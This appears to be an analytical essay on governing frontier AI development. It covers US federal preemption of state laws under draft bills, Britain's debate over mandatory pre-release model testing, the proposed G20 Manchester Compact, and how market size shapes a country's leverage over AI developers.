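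Publishing a critical report puts some pressure on the developer. Customers and investors might react to it, and if harm followed, victims could use it in a negligence case to show that the developer knew about the danger. These pressures work slowly and are weakest for a model that has no customers.

A power to order specific corrections would deal with the cases in between. If a verifier found that a company's test computers could reach the internet, the under secretary could give the company a week to isolate them and fine it for each day it was late. The company could quickly appeal to a judge, and could keep selling its existing models in the meantime. Such an order would require far less evidence than a recall and do much less harm if officials turned out to be wrong.

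## Dividing authority between governments by stage

The stage being regulated can also determine which government makes the rules. Officials in Ohio or Leeds can inspect a local hospital that uses a model, but nearly all the developers of the best models are in the United States or China. In Congress, the main dispute is whether American states should keep any power over how companies develop models. Governments elsewhere have to work out how much they can demand from foreign companies before those companies release a model.

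### The Great American AI Act

Supporters of preemption, in which federal law overrides state law, have tried broader methods. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a proposed moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. That December, President Trump told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but a president cannot repeal a state law by executive order.

The June 2026 draft of the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Obernolte and Trahan, 2026) would instead divide authority by stage. For three years, no state could make or enforce a law "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model. Development includes choosing the goals of training, training and fine-tuning the model, and deciding before deployment whether it is safe enough. States could still regulate anything that happens "upon or after" deployment. They would also keep their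 general laws and common-law claims such as negligence.

Federal duties would replace some of what the states lost. According to the Office of Representative Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)*, large developers would have to publish safety frameworks, report incidents and hire licensed auditors. State attorneys general could choose to receive the audit reports and could sue developers that broke the audit rules. They could not sue over a violation that the US attorney general was already pursuing, and a later federal suit would pause theirs.

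The ban on state laws would cover far more models than the federal duties. It applies to any AI model, while the duties apply only to developers with more than $50 million in yearly revenue that have begun training a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. If a small company trained a model to screen tenants, a state could not set special rules for the training, and the draft contains no federal rules to take their place. The state could still regulate how landlords used the model.

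### Borderline cases

California already requires developers of generative AI to publish a summary of their training data before they offer a system to the state's residents. The draft seems to allow this, since it specifically protects state laws on "distribution, offering, or use", and the duty arises only when a developer offers the system. Developers also remain free to choose their data. A developer could still argue that the law regulates training, because developers have to keep records of their data and may avoid material they would be embarrassed to list. A state ban on training models with medical records would be much harder to defend, unless it were part of a privacy law that applied to every use of those records.

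A state could not require developers to test a model before release, because the draft's definition of development includes that kind of evaluation. It might try to ban the sale of untested models instead, but the Supreme Court rejected a similar approach in *National Meat Association v. Harris* (2012). Federal law prevented states from adding their own rules for slaughterhouses, so California could not avoid that restriction by banning the sale of meat from pigs that could not walk. The June draft gives states a better argument, since it protects laws on offering a model. Requiring tests of models already on the market would be legally safer, but those tests would come too late to prevent a sudden catastrophe.

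Rules on chatbots for children are mostly safe from preemption. A state could require a chatbot to remind children that it is not human or to direct a suicidal user to a crisis line. A company can usually comply by changing the chatbot's instructions or adding a filter. A duty to train the underlying model differently would probably be preempted. The outcome is less clear for a rule that a chatbot must never encourage self-harm. The rule doesn't mention training, but if filters proved too unreliable, retraining might be the only way to comply.

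The draft is also unclear about models that a developer uses internally, because it defines "deploy" twice. In most of the bill, a developer deploys a model by making it available to a third party. For preemption, making the model "available for use" is enough. Read literally, the second definition would let states regulate a model once the developer's own staff start using it. California could cite this definition to defend its quarterly reports on internal use. A developer would reply that a model its engineers are still improving is still in development.

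Under the draft, lawsuits could address conduct that state legislators could not regulate. California's suit against OpenAI, for example, relies on general laws that the draft would leave in place. The state could not pass a law requiring AI developers to isolate their test computers, but a California judge could order OpenAI to do so after an accident. The draft would therefore push states towards acting after harm has occurred, even where a simple rule could have prevented it.

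### Federal minimums and maximums

The FRONTIER Act, as introduced in July, would preempt state law more narrowly. It would displace only state laws closely related to its own requirements, such as those on safety frameworks and audits, rather than every law that concerns development. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act would be the most likely to be displaced because they regulate much of the same subject matter. A state law on the training data of small models would probably have a better chance of surviving than under the June draft.

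The revision that Trahan summarised on 19 November would keep stronger state rules and make federal law a minimum, as HIPAA is for medical privacy. If the federal deadline for reporting an incident were 72 hours, a state could require a report within 24. Under a federal maximum, the 72-hour deadline would apply everywhere.

Sometimes neither the federal nor the state rule is clearly stronger. Suppose federal law lets a developer redact details of its security, while a state requires it to publish them. The state's rule gives the public more information but may also help a thief. A state might also require auditors it has licensed itself, which adds a rule but not clearly a stricter one. Courts would have to settle such cases unless Congress defined "stronger" carefully.

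### The case for one national rule

Developers rarely train a separate version of a frontier model for one state, so a strict state can in effect set the rule for people elsewhere who never voted for its legislators. The federal government has classified knowledge of weapons and foreign hackers that no state can match. The June draft would authorise $100 million a year for CAISI from 2027 to 2029, ten times what Congress set aside for its predecessor in 2024. Having several states build the same expertise would be wasteful.

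The cost of complying with many different laws, which supporters of preemption also cite, is a less persuasive reason to preempt state laws on frontier developers. Only a few companies are large enough to face the heaviest state duties, and a developer that has written a safety framework for California can reuse most of it in New York. Laws on hiring, lending and insurance differ more and affect many more businesses, yet the June draft leaves those to the states. The draft's division by stage is therefore easier to defend on national security grounds than on cost.

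The main argument against preemption is that states have passed frontier AI laws and Congress has not. If Congress blocked state laws and then imposed weak duties, or failed to fund the agency enforcing them, developers might face less oversight than they do now. States can also correct their mistakes faster than Congress. California began revising its definition of an incident within months of the Hugging Face break-in.

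The three-year limit on preemption reduces this risk, but three years is a long time in AI. The draft's audit requirement would also expire after three years, which would give both supporters and opponents of preemption a reason to negotiate a renewal. The ban on state laws would start at once, before the federal government had written regulations or licensed auditors. Congress could avoid this gap by delaying preemption until the federal system was working.

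Control of Congress changes in January 2027, and sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that has not passed. Democrats will have more influence over which bills get a hearing. Trahan's November revision is therefore probably a better guide to the next bill than the draft she and Obernolte released in June. But Trump can veto legislation until January 2029, and overriding him takes two-thirds of both chambers. He wants limits on state laws and has been reluctant to accept new federal rules, so a compromise would probably have to include some limits on states and some new federal rules.

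### Countries that import models

A government can regulate the use of a foreign model much as it regulates the use of a domestic one, without the developer's cooperation. Banks, hospitals and employers have local offices, licences and managers, and a regulator can fine them or tell them to stop using a product. EconoTimes' *Reynolds Says Britain Relies on Sector-Based AI Oversight* (2026) reports that Britain relies on this kind of oversight by sector. A bill before Parliament would also tighten cybersecurity rules for health, energy and water services and require them to report serious attacks within 24 hours.

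Before release, the developer's staff, computers and unreleased models are usually in another country. An importing government can't send inspectors there without permission. It can mainly threaten to keep the model off its market, but doing so would also hurt its own businesses, and the threat is weaker still against models with open weights.

Britain develops some frontier AI as well as importing it. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, so a British law could regulate some of that development directly. But the company's American parent could move sensitive work abroad, and the law would have much less power over OpenAI or Anthropic.

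An importer also depends on the developer's home government. In September 2026 the US government asked developers to withhold new models from Britain's AISI until the United States had tested them, then reversed the request in October. Developers had been giving AISI early access voluntarily, so Britain had no legal right to insist on it.

Such a delay could have used up much of AISI's time. In the earlier example of a model due for public launch on 1 April, AISI would have about two months if it could start at the same time as American officials, but only about one month if it had to wait for them to use their full 30 days.

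A British law penalising developers for refusing access might not have helped, because a developer would then have had to choose between offending the British government and offending the American one. American export controls can make this conflict worse. June's order against Anthropic, on its face, covered British testers too, and Parliament cannot authorise an American company to break American law.

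### The British dispute of December 2026

At the Doha Forum on Saturday 5 December, the head of MI6, Blaise Metreweli, called for independent testing of AI models before release. She addressed developers "from Silicon Valley to Shanghai" and also called for crisis hotlines with China (Constantin, 2026, *MI6 chief asks AI labs for pre-release testing and China hotlines*). Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026) reports that she compared such testing to safety assessments in aviation and drug development, and wanted it to cover open-weight models.

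Open-weight models cannot be recalled once released, but hosted models can be withdrawn, as Anthropic's shutdown of Fable 5 showed. Metreweli therefore overstated the problem when she told the forum that "Released models cannot be recalled". She also contrasted the £80 million a year that AISI receives with worldwide AI spending of more than £2 trillion, about 25,000 times as much. Most of that spending goes on things like chips and data centres, so the comparison doesn't show how much testing would be enough, but it does suggest that AISI could not test every important model thoroughly.

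The next day, Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, rejected a legal duty to test. He told the BBC that Britain might regulate and then find that it had "lost access to the frontier models" (Constantin, 2026, *UK business secretary rejects AI law over access to frontier models*). He also said that no single country could pass such a law on its own, and that it was "not as easy" as passing a law and watching the risks disappear (Corbett, 2026, *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away*). The Guardian reported that officials feared more specifically that AISI could lose its early access to American models if Britain created a new regulator.

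Metreweli and Reynolds disagreed less than the headlines suggested. She wanted testing before release to become normal practice, and he objected to making it compulsory. Liam Byrne, the Labour MP who chairs the Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, opposes Reynolds more directly. Byrne argues that Parliament can still set the terms for AI sold in Britain. His committee's report, *Guardrails for growth* (2026), lists what British law lacks, including a power to stop a dangerous model, safety evidence before release and statutory access to models.

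Reynolds is right that AISI's position is fragile, and September's request is good evidence of that, but his argument is a weaker reason to have no law at all. A duty to report incidents or hand over existing test results would burden a developer much less than a compulsory test, so it would be a poor reason to leave Britain. Developers also benefit from AISI's work on their safeguards, and a company that left could lose that help along with its British customers.

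A compulsory test would be riskier, because Britain could end up learning less than it would from voluntary testing. Developers already give AISI models before launch, so testing need not take much longer. But a law would need penalties for companies that refused, and perhaps a power to delay a model that did badly. A developer might then give AISI only what the law required, and withhold internal results or access to a model's reasoning that it might have shared voluntarily.

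### The Manchester Compact

The British government's alternative is an international agreement. Britain holds the presidency of the G20, a group of major economies, in 2027, and Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants to use it to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out four aims:

- People can control AI, tell when it is going wrong and step in.
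- Developers are open with governments and the public about risks, and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check that developers are managing the risks.
- AI benefits the public, and bad actors cannot get hold of it.

AISI is due to publish proposed international standards before the G20 meeting in Miami. Burnham has also offered AISI's expertise to other countries, and governments without their own testers could rely on it.

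The aims do not specify when any of this must happen. Independent experts could check a model before release, after it or once a year, and each choice would require different access. The announcement also leaves out what would happen to a developer that refused. This vagueness may help Britain bring countries together at first, but the compact would do little about dangerous releases unless the final text fixed a time for the checks.

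G20 declarations are not binding, and members reach them by consensus. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) argues that Britain can lead on safeguards but needs the support of the United States and China. Importers could still agree among themselves to set common rules on use and share the cost of testing. They would secure access to unreleased models only if together they were a market too valuable for developers to give up.

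Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that Britain intends to seek an international agreement before introducing its own AI law. Burnham has kept open the option of acting at home before the talks finish. This gives other countries and developers some reason to negotiate, though Reynolds's public doubts about a British law make early action by Britain less credible.

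### Whether market size changes the answer

An invented example shows why a large market has more influence. A developer earns $60 billion a year worldwide, including $2.4 billion in Britain and $12 billion in the EU. It would leave a market if staying cost more than it earns there. To keep the example simple, the developer earns nothing while a model is delayed and has no other costs.

| | Britain | EU |
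|---|---|---|
| Yearly revenue from the market | $2.4 billion | $12 billion |
| Cost of a one-month delay in that market only | $0.2 billion | $1 billion |
| Cost of a one-month delay worldwide | $5 billion | $5 billion |
| A fine of 3% of worldwide revenue | $1.8 billion | $1.8 billion |

If Britain demanded a test that delayed the launch everywhere by a month, the developer would do better to leave the British market, though it would accept the same demand from the EU. A delay in Britain alone would cost the developer little, so it would stay, but British customers would get the model a month late. If a new generation came out every eight weeks, they would be behind about half the time. The delay would also give Britain little protection from attackers abroad, who could use the model during that month.

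The EU's experience supports part of this, since the leading American developers continue to do business in Europe despite its rules on their models. But those rules don't require approval before a release, and the Commission has been able to enforce them for only four months, so the developers' willingness to stay is weak evidence of how they would respond to a stricter rule.

Even a large market can lose access to AI products. In 2024 Meta withheld its new Llama models that handle images as well as text from the EU because it considered European regulation unpredictable. Other companies have launched AI products in the EU months later than in the United States. These cases support Reynolds's concern that regulation can reduce access, though Europeans lost access to particular products, not to frontier AI as a whole.

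Smaller countries can sometimes win concessions too. When Italy's privacy regulator acted against ChatGPT in March 2023, OpenAI blocked the service there. It returned about four weeks later with clearer privacy information and a check on users' ages. Italy's position was stronger because it was enforcing EU-wide privacy law and its demands were easy to meet. The demands also concerned a product already in deployment, the stage at which an importing country has the most influence.

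A joint rule with the EU would give Britain more weight than a rule of its own. Britain could accept the safety report that developers already prepare for the EU, which would add almost nothing to their costs. The two could also agree to share test results, so that a developer that refused to cooperate with AISI would risk trouble in both markets. But an American export order would still apply, however much customers in the combined market were willing to pay.
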